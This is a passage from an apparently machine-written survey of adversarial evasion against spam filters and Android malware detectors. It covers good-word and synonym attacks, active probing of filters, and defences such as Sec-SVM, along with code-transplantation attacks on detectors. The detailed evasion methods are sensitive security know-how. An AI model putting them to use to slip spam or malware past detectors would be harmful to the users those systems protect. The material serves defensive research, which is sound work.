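The inflated probabilities often don't change the verdict. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, showed that when only the number of mistakes matters, a classifier can give badly wrong probabilities and still be optimal, as long as it gives the right class the higher probability. Here, 75% and 90% lead to the same verdict. Double counting changes the verdict only when the opposing evidence is strong enough to outweigh the duplicated evidence counted once, but not twice. If the email also contains an unrelated word that is five times likelier in legitimate mail, the correct odds of spam are 3 to 5, but naive Bayes calculates 9 to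 5 and flags the email. In ordinary mail such cases may be rare enough for the filter to work well on average.

A spammer can add correlated words to a message on purpose. Suppose business emails often end with a confidentiality notice containing ten words that always occur together, each three times as likely in legitimate mail as in spam. Because the words always occur together, the whole notice should multiply the odds of spam by 1/3, the same as any one of them. If a spammer pastes the notice at the bottom of a message whose other words favour spam by 1,000 to 1, the correct odds are still 333 to 1. Naive Bayes multiplies by 1/3 ten times, calculates odds of 1 to 59, and lets the message through. The spammer has changed ten features with one action, just as the malware author removed nine function names by loading a library at run time.

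### A tree of dependencies

An obvious repair is to let the filter learn some of the dependencies. In *Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt (1997) proposed tree-augmented naive Bayes, in which each feature may depend on the class and one other feature. Training computes the conditional mutual information between each pair of features, which measures how much one helps predict the other once the class is known. It then links the features into the tree with the largest total. The filter multiplies terms of the form P(xⱼ | xₖ, y), where k is the feature above j in the tree.

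With "transfer" placed below "wire" in the tree, "wire" contributes a factor of 3 and "transfer" contributes a factor of 1, because "transfer" always accompanies "wire" in both classes. The product is 3. Likewise, the ten words of the confidentiality notice together contribute a factor of 1/3. However, the tree can't represent a word that depends jointly on two others. Building it for 290,000 features would also take about 42 billion comparisons, so a mail filter would have to start from a much shorter list of words.

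A spammer can exploit even a filter that models dependence perfectly, by picking ten good words from ten unrelated topics instead of using a stock notice. If these words really are independent within each class of the training mail, the full factor of 1/59,049 is correct for that mail, and the tree gives the same answer as naive Bayes. The strange mixture of topics doesn't count against the message if it is equally rare in both classes, because the filter uses only the ratio of the two probabilities. The filter may describe the spam in its archive correctly, but this doesn't prevent the attack because the spammer no longer writes that kind of spam.

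### Good words against two filters

Lowd and Meek tested such attacks on naive Bayes and on a maximum entropy filter, which for yes/no features and two classes is the same as logistic regression. The maximum entropy filter also adds up word weights, but training sets all the weights together to make the correct labels as probable as possible. If "wire" and "transfer" always occur together, only the sum of their weights matters, so the filter can give them about 0.55 each instead of 1.10. Comparing the two filters therefore gives some indication of whether accounting for dependence helps against an attacker.

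The data came from Hotmail users who had volunteered to label some of their mail. Lowd and Meek trained on 500,000 messages from before May 1, 2004, and tested on 10,000 messages that other users received in the following week. They set the naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters to each flag 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to labelling errors. At that setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

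To compare how easily the filters could be fooled, they rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. The most negative weight was −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter, so a single word could move the median blocked message 63% of the way to the threshold in the maximum entropy filter, which was the more accurate of the two.

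In a passive attack, the spammer has to guess which words are good. Random dictionary words made his messages look more like spam, because many spammers were already using them. Common English words worked, but each message needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. The most effective words were those much more frequent in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam. With Reuters news articles as the sample of English, it took 112 such words to get past naive Bayes and 735 to get past the maximum entropy filter. With messages from Usenet discussion groups, it took 257 and 149, respectively.

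In an active attack, the spammer can send test messages and see the filter's verdicts. He starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the verdict flips, which gives him a message that is only just spam. He then adds dictionary words to that message, one per test, and records as good words those that change the verdict to legitimate. A longer version also finds the strongest good words by checking whether each can outweigh various spam words.

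| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The filter that could account for dependence was slightly harder to fool by guesswork than naive Bayes, but much easier to fool with active attacks, in which the attacker experiments on the filter. Those attacks needed only about a third as many words. Lowd and Meek attribute this to the filter's larger weights. The weights are probably larger because joint training can give a word more weight than its own frequencies justify if that corrects errors elsewhere, as with the suppressor feature in the Gaussian example. When they trained the filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, the active attacks needed 60%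 to 100% more words, but naive Bayes was still harder to fool. The experiment shows that a filter can avoid double counting, make fewer errors on ordinary mail and still be easier to evade. It can't show that modelling dependence made the filter easier to evade, because the two filters also differ in other ways.

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They altered spam by adding up to 100 words from a list of 1,000, stopping as soon as a message got through. With the strongest words added, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter blocked 99.9% less. After they added 5,000 messages to the training data, with the spam among them altered in the same way, both filters blocked about as much altered spam as they had blocked ordinary spam before. But retraining helps only if defenders can do it faster than spammers find new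 words, and Lowd and Meek say they assume and hope that defenders can.

### Judging the parts of an email separately

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, looked for a defence that doesn't need examples of the attack. All the filters so far add good and bad words into one total, which lets enough good words cancel any amount of spam. Jorgensen and colleagues instead divide each email into parts and call the email spam if at least one part is spam. In their model, the probability that an email is legitimate is the product of the probabilities that its parts are:

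P(legitimate | email) = ∏ⱼ P(legitimate | part j)

Suppose the sales pitch on its own has a 95% probability of being spam and a block of good words has a 1% probability. The email containing both then has a probability of 1 − 0.05 × 0.99, or about 95%. Ordinary logistic regression with no intercept would add the two log-odds, 2.94 and −4.60, and give a probability of only 16%.

The result depends on how the filter divides the email. The simplest method cuts it in half. The most successful one, called split-term, uses word frequencies in the training data to sort the words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups. Good words added to the email then go into the legitimate-looking group, so they can't dilute the spam-like one.

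Jorgensen and colleagues sorted 36,674 emails from a 2006 public corpus by date, divided them into eleven batches, and trained on each batch before testing on the next. They added up to 500 good words to a random half of the test spam. The table gives recall, the share of spam a filter catches, at a threshold where 90% of flagged messages were spam.

| Filter | Recall without attack | Recall with 500 good words in half of the spam |
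|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Split in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Linear-score baseline: SVM | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |

A filter that caught every unaltered message and missed every altered one would have a recall of 0.5, so naive Bayes did about as badly as it could under this attack. Only about 10% of the added words were among the 500 features the filters used.

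The filter that cuts emails in half is easy to defeat, as its recall dropped to 0.506 when Jorgensen and colleagues scattered the good words through the message instead of putting them at the end. Scattering has no effect on split-term, which ignores word order. But when a spammer knew every good word among the features and added them all to every message, the recall of split-term fell to 0.74 and that of the three ordinary filters fell below 0.06. Jorgensen and colleagues regard all the filters as defeated in that case, though they consider such complete knowledge unrealistic.

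Logistic regression trained only on spam-like words was immune to the good-word attack, but its recall never exceeded 0.723. Legitimate-looking words help prevent false alarms, so a filter that ignores them has to let more spam through to keep false alarms low.

Retraining on attacked mail also worked in these experiments. After Jorgensen and colleagues added 30 good words to half of the training spam, good words in a test message began to count as evidence of spam. They caution that this works only if the next attack uses the same words. Split-term needs no retraining, but it relies on recognising the spam-like words, and the experiments included no defence against spammers who disguise them. A spammer who writes "cash" where the filter has learned "money" can empty the spam-like group without adding any good words.

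### What a synonym costs the spammer

In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, argued that the usual measure of an attacker's effort overlooks this kind of replacement. Lowd and Meek had proposed a cost that adds up the changes to individual features:

c(x′, xᴬ) = Σᵢ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᴬᵢ|

Here xᴬ is the email the spammer would ideally send, x′ is the one he sends, and aᵢ is the importance of word i to him. If every aᵢ is 1, replacing "money" with "cash" has a cost of 2, because one feature changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. But the advertisement is practically unchanged for the spammer.

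Li and Vorobeychik therefore give each word i an equivalence class Fᵢ, the set of words that can stand in for it. These may be synonyms or misspellings such as "claerance" for "clearance". The new cost is

c(x′, xᴬ) = Σᵢ min aᵢ |x′ⱼ − xᴬᵢ|

where the minimum runs over the words j in Fᵢ that the spammer has changed. Take a class that contains only "money" and "cash". After the swap, "cash" has the value that "money" had, and "money" has the value that "cash" had, so both terms are zero and the replacement is free. Deleting "money" without a replacement still costs 1. With a budget of 5, the old formula allows two swaps and the new one allows any number. Treating synonyms as completely free probably exaggerates, since a clumsy substitute may cost some sales, but the old formula errs in the direction that makes a filter look safer than it is.

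### Why a shorter word list helps the spammer

Engineers usually train spam filters on a selection of words, because a shorter list is faster to process and less prone to overfitting. Suppose a filter gives "money" a weight of 1.8 and "cash" a weight of 1.4. An engineer who needs to shorten the list keeps "money", the stronger clue, and drops "cash", which makes almost no difference on ordinary mail. But when a spammer replaces "money" with "cash", the message's score falls by 1.8 in the shortened filter and by only 0.4 in the original, which still counts "cash".

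An L1 penalty can have the same effect without explicit selection, because it may put all the weight on one of several equally useful features, as with the copied import-table columns.

Li and Vorobeychik measured the effect on email from the energy company Enron. In each of five rounds they trained on 3,172 emails and tested on 2,000, with equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages. They ranked 3,000 features by the difference between a word's frequency in spam and in legitimate mail, and kept between 5 and 1,000 of them. They then trained naive Bayes, a linear SVM, an RBF SVM and a neural network on each selection. A simulated attacker altered the test spam with a variant of Lowd and Meek's algorithm, using one of the two cost formulas. Two words counted as equivalent if they differed by at most two letters.

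Error was typically lowest with a moderate number of features when there was no attacker, but the best number tended to be larger when there was one, even though extra features raise the risk of overfitting. When much of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the error, and substitution could raise the error further. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) extended this work by allowing substitutions of up to three and then four letters, and found that the larger classes gave the attacker still more power.

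Equivalence between words is different from correlation. "Wire" and "transfer" have high covariance because they appear together, but neither can replace the other. "Money" and "cash" can replace each other, yet they may be only weakly or even negatively correlated, because a writer often picks just one. A defender who looks only at Σ, or at a tree learned from the same data, may therefore miss the substitutions an attacker will use. Finding them requires knowledge of the language, or of whatever else the attacker can vary. Li and Vorobeychik give the example of Unix scripts, where "cp file1 file2" and "cat file1 > file2" both copy a file.

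### Merging the substitutes

The simplest remedy in the 2014 paper is equivalence-based classification. An engineer sorts the features into equivalence classes and replaces each class with a single feature, which is 1 if any member of the class appears in the email. If the features are word counts, the new feature can be their total. Swapping "money" for "cash" then leaves the feature vector unchanged. Merging also stops the filter from counting two synonyms as separate evidence when an email contains both.

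However, a class can group words with different uses. "Cash" and "case" differ by one letter, so a two-letter rule makes them equivalent, and a lawyer's emails start to resemble spam. In tests against an attacker on the Enron data, the method often did better than two versions of an earlier game-theoretic classifier that Li and Vorobeychik considered state of the art. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, a smaller collection with five times as much legitimate mail as spam, where even an ordinary SVM had a fairly low error rate.

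### Training against the spammer's best reply

Their second method treats filtering as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the others respond. The defender chooses the weights w of a linear filter. Each spam message in the training set then represents a separate spammer, who looks for the cheapest alteration that gets a legitimate verdict. If he finds none within his budget, he sends the original. Writing F(xⱼ; w) for the message he ends up sending, the defender solves

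min over w of α Σ ℓ(−w·xⱼ) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(w·F(xⱼ; w)) + λ‖w‖₁

The first sum covers legitimate emails and the second covers spam. The function ℓ is the hinge loss, which SVMs also use, and α sets the relative importance of false alarms and missed spam. The last term is an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful words to zero.

Under this objective, dropping a synonym raises the defender's loss. If the filter puts all its weight on "money", the simulated spammers switch to "cash", and the loss in the second sum rises. The filter can reduce that loss by giving "cash" a weight too, despite the penalty. Training therefore balances the benefits of a short word list against the openings it would give spammers.

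F depends on w in a complicated way, because every change to the filter can change every spammer's reply. Li and Vorobeychik turn the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Yes/no variables represent which alteration each spammer picks. There are too many possible alterations to list, so they start with a random few. They solve for w, compute the spammers' replies to that filter, add any new ones to the list, and repeat until no new replies appear. They also group the spam into 100 clusters and use one representative spammer for each.

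On Enron, Ling-spam and a set of internet advertisements, the resulting filters had lower error under attack than all the alternatives, including equivalence-based classification and an ordinary SVM. This held both when the attacker had 5 test queries and a cost budget of 5, and when the attacker had 10 queries and a budget of 20. On Ling-spam, the filter also spread its weight over more words as the attacker's query budget grew, as expected from the argument about short word lists. The simulated attacker followed the same model that the filter had been trained against, which favours the method.

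A more serious limitation is the number of features the method can handle. The 2014 paper describes the method as practical for realistic problems, but *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) puts its limit at 10 to 30 features. A method that can handle only 30 words is of little use to a mail provider deciding which synonyms to keep.

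Their replacement is a retraining loop that trains any ordinary classifier, computes each spammer's best reply, adds the replies to the training data as spam, and repeats until there are no new ones, usually after 5 to 20 rounds. The training data then contain each spammer's best reply to the final filter, so the training loss includes the whole loss under attack. Its other terms can't be negative, so the loss under attack can't exceed the training loss. This guarantee fails if real spammers find better replies than the simulated ones. On Enron data with 30 features, the loop did nearly as well as the game-based method and ran much faster. The 2018 paper applied it to thousands of features and reported that it still worked reasonably well when attackers behaved differently from the attack model.

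Lowd and Meek's retraining used one fixed list of good words, while this loop lets the simulated spammer respond to each new filter. Unlike retraining on real attacks, it also doesn't require the defender to wait for spammers to act and then pay people to label the results.

### Choosing words with the attacker in mind

A defender who needs a short list for speed can take evasion into account when choosing the words. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, select a set θ of m features that maximises

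G(θ) + λS(θ)

where G is the accuracy on unaltered mail and S is the average number of words that a spammer must change to evade the filter. Their procedure starts with no features. At each step it tries every remaining word, trains a classifier with that word included, simulates attacks on it, and keeps the word with the best combined score.

They tested this with a linear SVM on a 2007 corpus of about 75,000 emails, using 2,500 for training and 2,500 for testing in each of five runs. They tuned λ so that the filter would catch at most 1% less ordinary spam, with false alarms held at 1% of legitimate mail. On unaltered mail, ordinary selection and their method did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Under attack, their method caught significantly more spam at every attack strength they tried, even when the spammer didn't know the filter and had to practise on a substitute trained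 on 500 emails. Such a spammer could still evade the filter almost every time by changing up to 20 words, provided he knew which words it used.

Calculating S is slow. Selecting 400 words out of 500 means trying 120,200 sets, and the five-fold cross-validation that Zhang and colleagues used raises this to about 600,000 rounds of training and simulated attack. They hoped to replace S with weight evenness, a quick measure of how uniformly a classifier spreads its weight over its features. Earlier researchers had assumed that an even spread makes evasion harder, because the attacker has to change more features. But across 200 linear classifiers, evenness had almost no correlation with the number of changes needed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because evenness doesn't measure where the data lies. A filter with even weights may still be easy to evade if most spam is close to its boundary.

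Their measure of effort also has the weakness that Li and Vorobeychik identified. It counts changed words, so removing "money" counts as one change whether or not the spammer has a synonym for it. Before running their procedure, they also used an ordinary selection method to cut more than 20,000 words to 500, which may have removed many of the substitutes. The procedure improves the choice among the remaining words, but it can't cover a synonym that was already removed.

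### After word counts

These filters are now mostly of historical interest. Large mail providers rely on neural networks that process words in context and on checks of the sender's identity and reputation. Word-count scores are still one component of open-source filters such as SpamAssassin. Sender checks help against good-word attacks because a spammer can't improve a mail server's reputation by adding text to a message.

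Neural filters can also learn some equivalences that Li and Vorobeychik had to specify by hand. A network represents words as vectors and tends to give similar vectors to words with similar uses, such as "money" and "cash". In 2023 Google announced that Gmail's spam classifier now used RETVec, a text encoder trained to give a word and its misspelled or disguised forms nearly the same vector.

Lowd and Meek pointed out in 2005 that a filter might look for lists of unrelated words, and that a spammer could respond by using a language model to work the words into plausible sentences. Current language models do this easily and can reword the advertisement at the same time.

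## Android malware: spreading weight over many features

A filter that relies on "money" and gives no weight to "cash" loses its evidence when a spammer replaces the first word with the second. Keeping every word on the list doesn't fully prevent this, because training can still put most of the weight on a few strong features and very little on weaker ones that carry the same information. Several defences therefore spread the weight more evenly, so that an attacker has to change many features to get past the classifier. The most detailed tests of this idea come from Android malware detection.

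### How a strong feature crowds out weak ones

Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006), in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, call the problem weight undertraining. They take their main example from Dean Pomerleau, who trained neural networks to steer vehicles in the 1990s. One network was trained on a dirt road with a ditch always on the right. It steered well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, when the ditch was on the left. The ditch had predicted the steering so well during training that the network never learned to use the inputs that responded weakly to the edges of the road.

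Undertraining differs from overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. The ditch predicted the right steering angle on the training drive, so it was not a chance pattern.

A penalty on large weights encourages this. Suppose the right label depends on the sum of ten weak features, and an eleventh feature, x_S, equals α times that sum. A linear classifier can reproduce the sum by putting a weight v on each weak feature and a weight w_S on the strong one, as long as αw_S + v = 1. The combination with the smallest L2 penalty, w_S² + 10v², has

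v = 1 / (10α² + 1)

Each weak feature would need a weight of 1 without the strong feature, but with it gets 1/11 if α = 1 and only 1/91 if α = 3. If the strong feature drops to zero, the remaining score still has the right sign, but it is so small that minor errors in the estimated weights can outweigh it.

Sutton and colleagues ran almost this experiment, but with a little noise in the strong feature. They trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples and repeated the test on 100 random datasets for each value of α. Removing the strong feature at test time made no difference when it was only weakly informative, but it made the classifier much less accurate when the feature was highly informative, even though the ten weak features still contained the same information.

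Their remedy, feature bagging, trains separate models on different groups of features and averages them, so that the strong features in one group can't crowd out those in another. They tried it on two language tasks with conditional random fields, which extend logistic regression to sequences of words. F1, the standard accuracy score, rose from 85.45% to 86.61% for finding names in news articles and from 94.34% to 94.77% for finding noun phrases. One version averages the weights of the separate models, producing weights that ordinary training could have chosen but didn't. The tests used ordinary text with nothing removed, so they show a gain in accuracy but give little evidence of how the method would hold up against an attacker.

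### Training for the loss of any K features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, train a classifier directly for the worst case. They assume that an opponent can delete up to K features from each example by setting them to zero, and will pick the ones whose removal harms the classifier most.

In a linear classifier, feature j contributes ywⱼxⱼ to the margin, the amount by which an example is on the correct side of the boundary. The opponent therefore deletes the K features with the largest contributions. If s is the sum of those contributions, the hinge loss under attack is

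max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s)

A spam message might score 2.6 from four words that contribute 1.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. Deleting the two strongest leaves 0.7, which is less than the required margin of 1, so the loss is 0.3. If each word contributed 0.65, the score would still be 2.6, but deleting any two would leave 1.3 and the loss would be zero. An ordinary SVM's hinge loss is zero in both cases, so only the new loss favours the even weights.

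Training minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the sum of these losses over the training set. This is a minimax problem because the engineer picks the weights that minimise the loss after the opponent has maximised it. Trying every deletion would take too long, but the sum of the K largest contributions can be found by solving a small linear program. Globerson and Roweis replace that program with its dual, an equivalent minimisation, which gives a single quadratic program that standard software can solve. It has on the order of nd variables for n examples and d features, compared with n + d for an ordinary SVM, and they considered it practical for about a thousand examples and a thousand features.

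They tested the method on SpamBase, a public collection of 4,601 emails described by 57 terms, of which 39.4% are spam. They trained on 50 emails, tuned on 200 and tested on 300, deleting up to 50 terms from the test emails. Their classifier made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM, even with nothing deleted. On 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, described by 185 terms, their classifier also beat the SVM with up to 20 terms deleted. With more deletions, both classifiers did no better than labelling every message legitimate.

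These tests favour the method in two ways. An SVM trained on 50 emails is likely to overfit, and Globerson and Roweis suggest this as a reason their method did better on unaltered mail. The tests also deleted features at random, whereas a spammer would choose which ones to remove. Separately, training doesn't prepare the filter for added good words, because the opponent in the model can only delete features.

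The method also lets the opponent delete a different set of features from each example. Globerson and Roweis considered a version in which the same K features disappear from every example, as when spammers stop using keywords from an old news topic. That version is less pessimistic, but they found an efficient way to solve it only when there are few possible sets of features to delete.

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, tried to make a classifier's weights more even by reweighting the features. This can work because of the L2 penalty. If an engineer halves the values of a strong feature, the classifier needs twice the weight to get the same effect from it, and the penalty on that weight quadruples. Moving some of the weight to other features then lowers the total penalty.

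### Drebin and five kinds of attack

Drebin is an Android malware detector that Daniel Arp and colleagues published in 2014. It uses static analysis, which means it examines an app without running it, and is light enough to run on a phone. It reads the app's manifest, which lists the app's components, the hardware it uses and the permissions it requests, such as permission to send text messages. It also searches the compiled code for network addresses and calls to sensitive system functions. Each of these items is a feature with value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and a linear SVM adds up the weights of those present. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) explains that Drebin also reports the features that contributed most to each verdict, with their weights. This report helps analysts, but an attacker could also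 use it to decide what to change.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, tested how easily an attacker could evade Drebin. They used 121,329 benign apps and 5,615 malicious ones. An app counted as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. In each of ten runs, they trained on 30,000 apps, set aside another 30,000 for the attacker to learn from, and tested on the rest. They split the apps at random rather than by date, so the results don't show how well the detector detects newer malware. Drebin extracted more than a million features from these apps, and the researchers kept the 10,000 whose frequencies differed most between malicious and benign apps.

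They compared the ordinary SVM with their own version, Sec-SVM, and with an ensemble of 50 SVMs. Each SVM in the ensemble trained on a random 80% of the examples and half of the features, and the ensemble averaged their weights, much as in feature bagging. The table describes the five attack scenarios. All detection rates are for a threshold that flags 1% of benign apps.

| Scenario | What the attacker has | Result |
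|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malware | Nothing | Ensemble detects over 96%; SVM and Sec-SVM slightly less |
| Obfuscation | A commercial tool that disguises code | Detection stays at 90% or more |
| Mimicry | Similar apps and the list of features | Less effective than the two attacks below |
| Limited knowledge | Also the learning algorithm, to train a substitute | Sec-SVM's detection falls much more slowly than the others' |
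| Perfect knowledge | The detector's actual weights | SVM falls to 60% after 2 changes, Sec-SVM after 15 |

The obfuscation tool DexGuard has little effect because it leaves the manifest mostly intact and doesn't rename system functions. Its strongest setting encrypts most of the app's code, but some features remain.

In the last three scenarios, the attacker ranks features by the size of their estimated weights and changes them in that order. He adds absent features that have negative weights and, in the stronger version of the attack, also removes code features that have positive ones. Demontis and colleagues never let him remove anything from the manifest, because an app without its permissions would stop working. They simulated these changes on feature vectors and assumed that he could add each feature independently of the others.

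### A limit on every weight

Sec-SVM solves the ordinary SVM problem with one extra condition, a lower and an upper limit on each weight:

wₖˡᵇ ≤ wₖ ≤ wₖᵘᵇ for every feature k

The limits don't make training much harder. After each step of the usual optimisation, the algorithm moves any weight outside its limits back to the nearest limit.

Changing one yes/no feature can lower the score by at most the largest absolute weight, written ‖w‖∞. An attacker who starts from an app with score f(x) therefore needs at least

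f(x) / ‖w‖∞

changes to bring the score to zero. In the experiments, the largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM, 1 in the ensemble and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. If an app scored 2.8 in all three, the attacker would need at least two, three and six changes, respectively, for a benign verdict.

Sec-SVM limits the size of each weight, but the hinge loss still pushes the score of each malicious training app towards 1 or more. Training can then reach those scores only by using more features, which is why the limits help the defender. Halving every weight and the intercept wouldn't help, because it would also halve the app's score.

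To choose the limits, Demontis and colleagues tried upper values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and lower values of -0.1, -0.5 and -1. They scored each combination by its detection rate on unaltered apps plus 0.01 times its average detection rate under the perfect-knowledge attack. The small factor kept them from choosing limits that improved security but greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

Under that attack, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's fell to 60% after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues describe this as about a tenfold improvement, although the ratio is 7.5.

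Sec-SVM also changed which features the attacker modified. Against the ordinary SVM, the attacker mostly added features, most often a call that reads the text of an SMS message. Only 2.4% of the malware contained this call, and the SVM treated it as evidence that an app was benign. The search for Sec-SVM's weight limits had allowed larger weights for malicious features than for benign ones, so the attacker mostly had to remove features. He often removed a call that looks up the phone's network operator, which 46% of the malware contained.

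Removing a feature is harder than adding one. To hide a function call, the attacker can encrypt the code that makes it, but the decryption code may contain other suspicious calls, and a small mistake can stop the app from running. The comparison of two changes with fifteen counts additions and removals equally, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

Sec-SVM gives up the speed and simplicity of a sparse detector, which uses few features, in exchange for robustness to evasion. Demontis and colleagues also trained a Sec-SVM on manifest features alone, because the attacker couldn't remove them, but this version detected considerably less unaltered malware.

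Limiting the weights can't help if malware and benign apps have the same features. After many changes, the mimicry attack produced feature vectors so close to those of benign apps that no classifier could reliably tell them apart. Demontis and colleagues' case for Sec-SVM depends largely on their argument that an attacker would struggle to make so many changes in a real app without breaking it.

### Which penalty suits which attack

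As the example from Dan and colleagues showed, spreading evidence over many features helps against a few separate edits but not against a slight shift in every feature. The difference follows from a general result about norms. Suppose the attacker can make any change δ whose size, measured by the Lp norm, is at most ε. He can then lower a linear score by at most

ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The Lq norm is the dual of the Lp norm. L1 and L∞ are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. For yes/no features, the L1 norm of a change is the number of features changed.

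The following table compares a classifier that puts a weight of 1 on one feature with another that puts a weight of 0.316 on each of ten features. Both weight vectors have an L2 norm of 1. The attacker has a budget of 1 in each row, and the features can take any value.

| Attacker's budget limits | Greatest loss of score | One weight of 1 | Ten weights of 0.316 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes (L1) | ‖w‖∞ | 1 | 0.32 |
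| Straight-line distance (L2) | ‖w‖₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Change to each feature (L∞) | ‖w‖₁ | 1 | 3.16 |

Spreading the weight reduces the damage by two-thirds in the first row and more than triples it in the last.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor extended this relationship to training. As Biggio and Roli summarise, they showed that training a linear SVM against the worst changes within a given budget is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. The L2 penalty in an ordinary SVM therefore prepares it for an attacker who changes many features a little. A penalty on ‖w‖∞ is the better choice if the attacker is expected to make a few large edits, and a penalty on ‖w‖₁ if they are expected to make small changes to every feature. Sec-SVM's limits have nearly the same effect as a penalty on ‖w‖∞, and Demontis and colleagues cite the equivalence to support their design. *Secure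 Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) also recommends choosing the penalty to suit the expected attack, and supports this with experiments on spam and PDF malware.

However, none of these budgets describes an attacker who can change a whole group of features with a single action. An action that changes m features can lower the score by up to m‖w‖∞. Sec-SVM typically limits each weight to 0.5, so an action that changes nine features could lower its score by as much as 4.5, more than changing any single feature could lower the ordinary SVM's score. Group actions also work against the ordinary SVM, so this doesn't make Sec-SVM the weaker of the two. But counting changed features can greatly overstate the attacker's work.

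Spreading weight from a strong feature to its weaker correlates protects the detector only if the attacker has to alter each of them separately. The nine copied import-table columns are poor backups for each other because one action removes them all. The edges of Pomerleau's road would have been more useful as backups for the ditch, since they stayed visible when the ditch changed sides.

The method of Globerson and Roweis has the same difficulty. To protect against the loss of nine related features, an engineer would have to set K to at least 9, which would also train the classifier to withstand the loss of any nine unrelated ones. That may sacrifice a lot of useful evidence to guard against combinations no attacker could easily remove.

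An engineer who knew the groups could limit each group's total weight instead. For features that always appear and disappear together, the condition would be

|Σⱼ wⱼ| ≤ u, with j running over the features in the group

This would keep the training problem convex and therefore practical to solve. However, the engineer would need to know which features an attacker can change together with one action. Correlations in the training data offer only clues, because features can occur together for reasons that don't constrain the attacker.

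### Transplanted code

Attackers can also add features in groups. Pierazzi and colleagues built their evasive Android apps by automated software transplantation, which copies working code from one program into another. Code taken from a benign app brings its benign-looking features along. It also brings side-effect features, which the attacker can't leave out if the transplant is to be valid. If the attacker wants to change the feature vector x by δ, the finished app z′ has

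φ(z′) = x + δ + η

where η contains the side effects. Some of them may look suspicious to the detector and cancel part of the gain.

Suppose a malicious app scores 2.8 in Sec-SVM, and a transplant adds twelve features weighted −0.3 each and three side-effect features weighted +0.2 each. The score changes by −3.6 + 0.6 = −3.0 to −0.2, so the app is classified as benign. The attacker has changed all fifteen features with one automated operation.

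Demontis and colleagues had good reason to think that making many changes would be difficult. An attacker can easily add features in code that never runs, but a defender can ignore code that the rest of the app never calls. Inserting calls into code that does run is riskier because the calls may interfere with the program. Pierazzi and colleagues designed their attack with these problems in mind, so that it meets all the conditions they set for changes to real objects.

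Pierazzi and colleagues' attack evaded both Drebin and Sec-SVM on a dataset of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. *More Is Never Less* (2026) notes that the attack produced an evasive version of every malware sample in all four configurations they studied. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that existing defences are insufficient and that someone could realistically offer evasive malware as a service.

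This result undermines the claim that too many changes will break the app. Pierazzi and colleagues also criticise earlier attacks for capping the number of changed features, a limit they find matters less when the attacker modifies real software. Sec-SVM may still force the attacker to transplant more code, which an analyst may notice more easily. But the attacker needs only a few minutes of computing per app to produce malware that gets through.

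The side effects of a transplant help the defender only if they are suspicious enough to cancel its benefit. An attacker with many benign apps to copy from can look for code that lowers the malware score overall, even if some of its features raise it. Spreading the weights evenly may make this search easier, because benign code can then combine many small negative weights. The size of this effect depends on the lower limits on the weights, which the tuning by Demontis and colleagues kept closer to zero than the upper limits.

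### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Drebin's features to compare defences, although many newer detectors are neural networks. *DeepTrust* (2025) reports that a competition at the 2025 IEEE SaTML conference on machine-learning security limited entrants to these features, up to 1,461,078 of them. Its benchmark has separate tracks for altered feature vectors and altered apps.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, found that earlier tests had made several neural-network defences look safer than they were. Most of the attacks in those tests came from image recognition, where a pixel can change by a small fraction. Android features are usually 0 or 1, so researchers had to round the altered values. If an attack moves a feature from 0 to 0.3, rounding at 0.5 discards the change, even if the attack needed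 it to succeed.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi developed a better rounding method and applied it to existing attacks. Against PAD-SMA, the most robust defence they tested, one of these attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time with their rounding and 8.3% with the next best method. They then designed σ-binary, an attack for yes/no features that searches for the fewest changes needed to get malware classified as benign.

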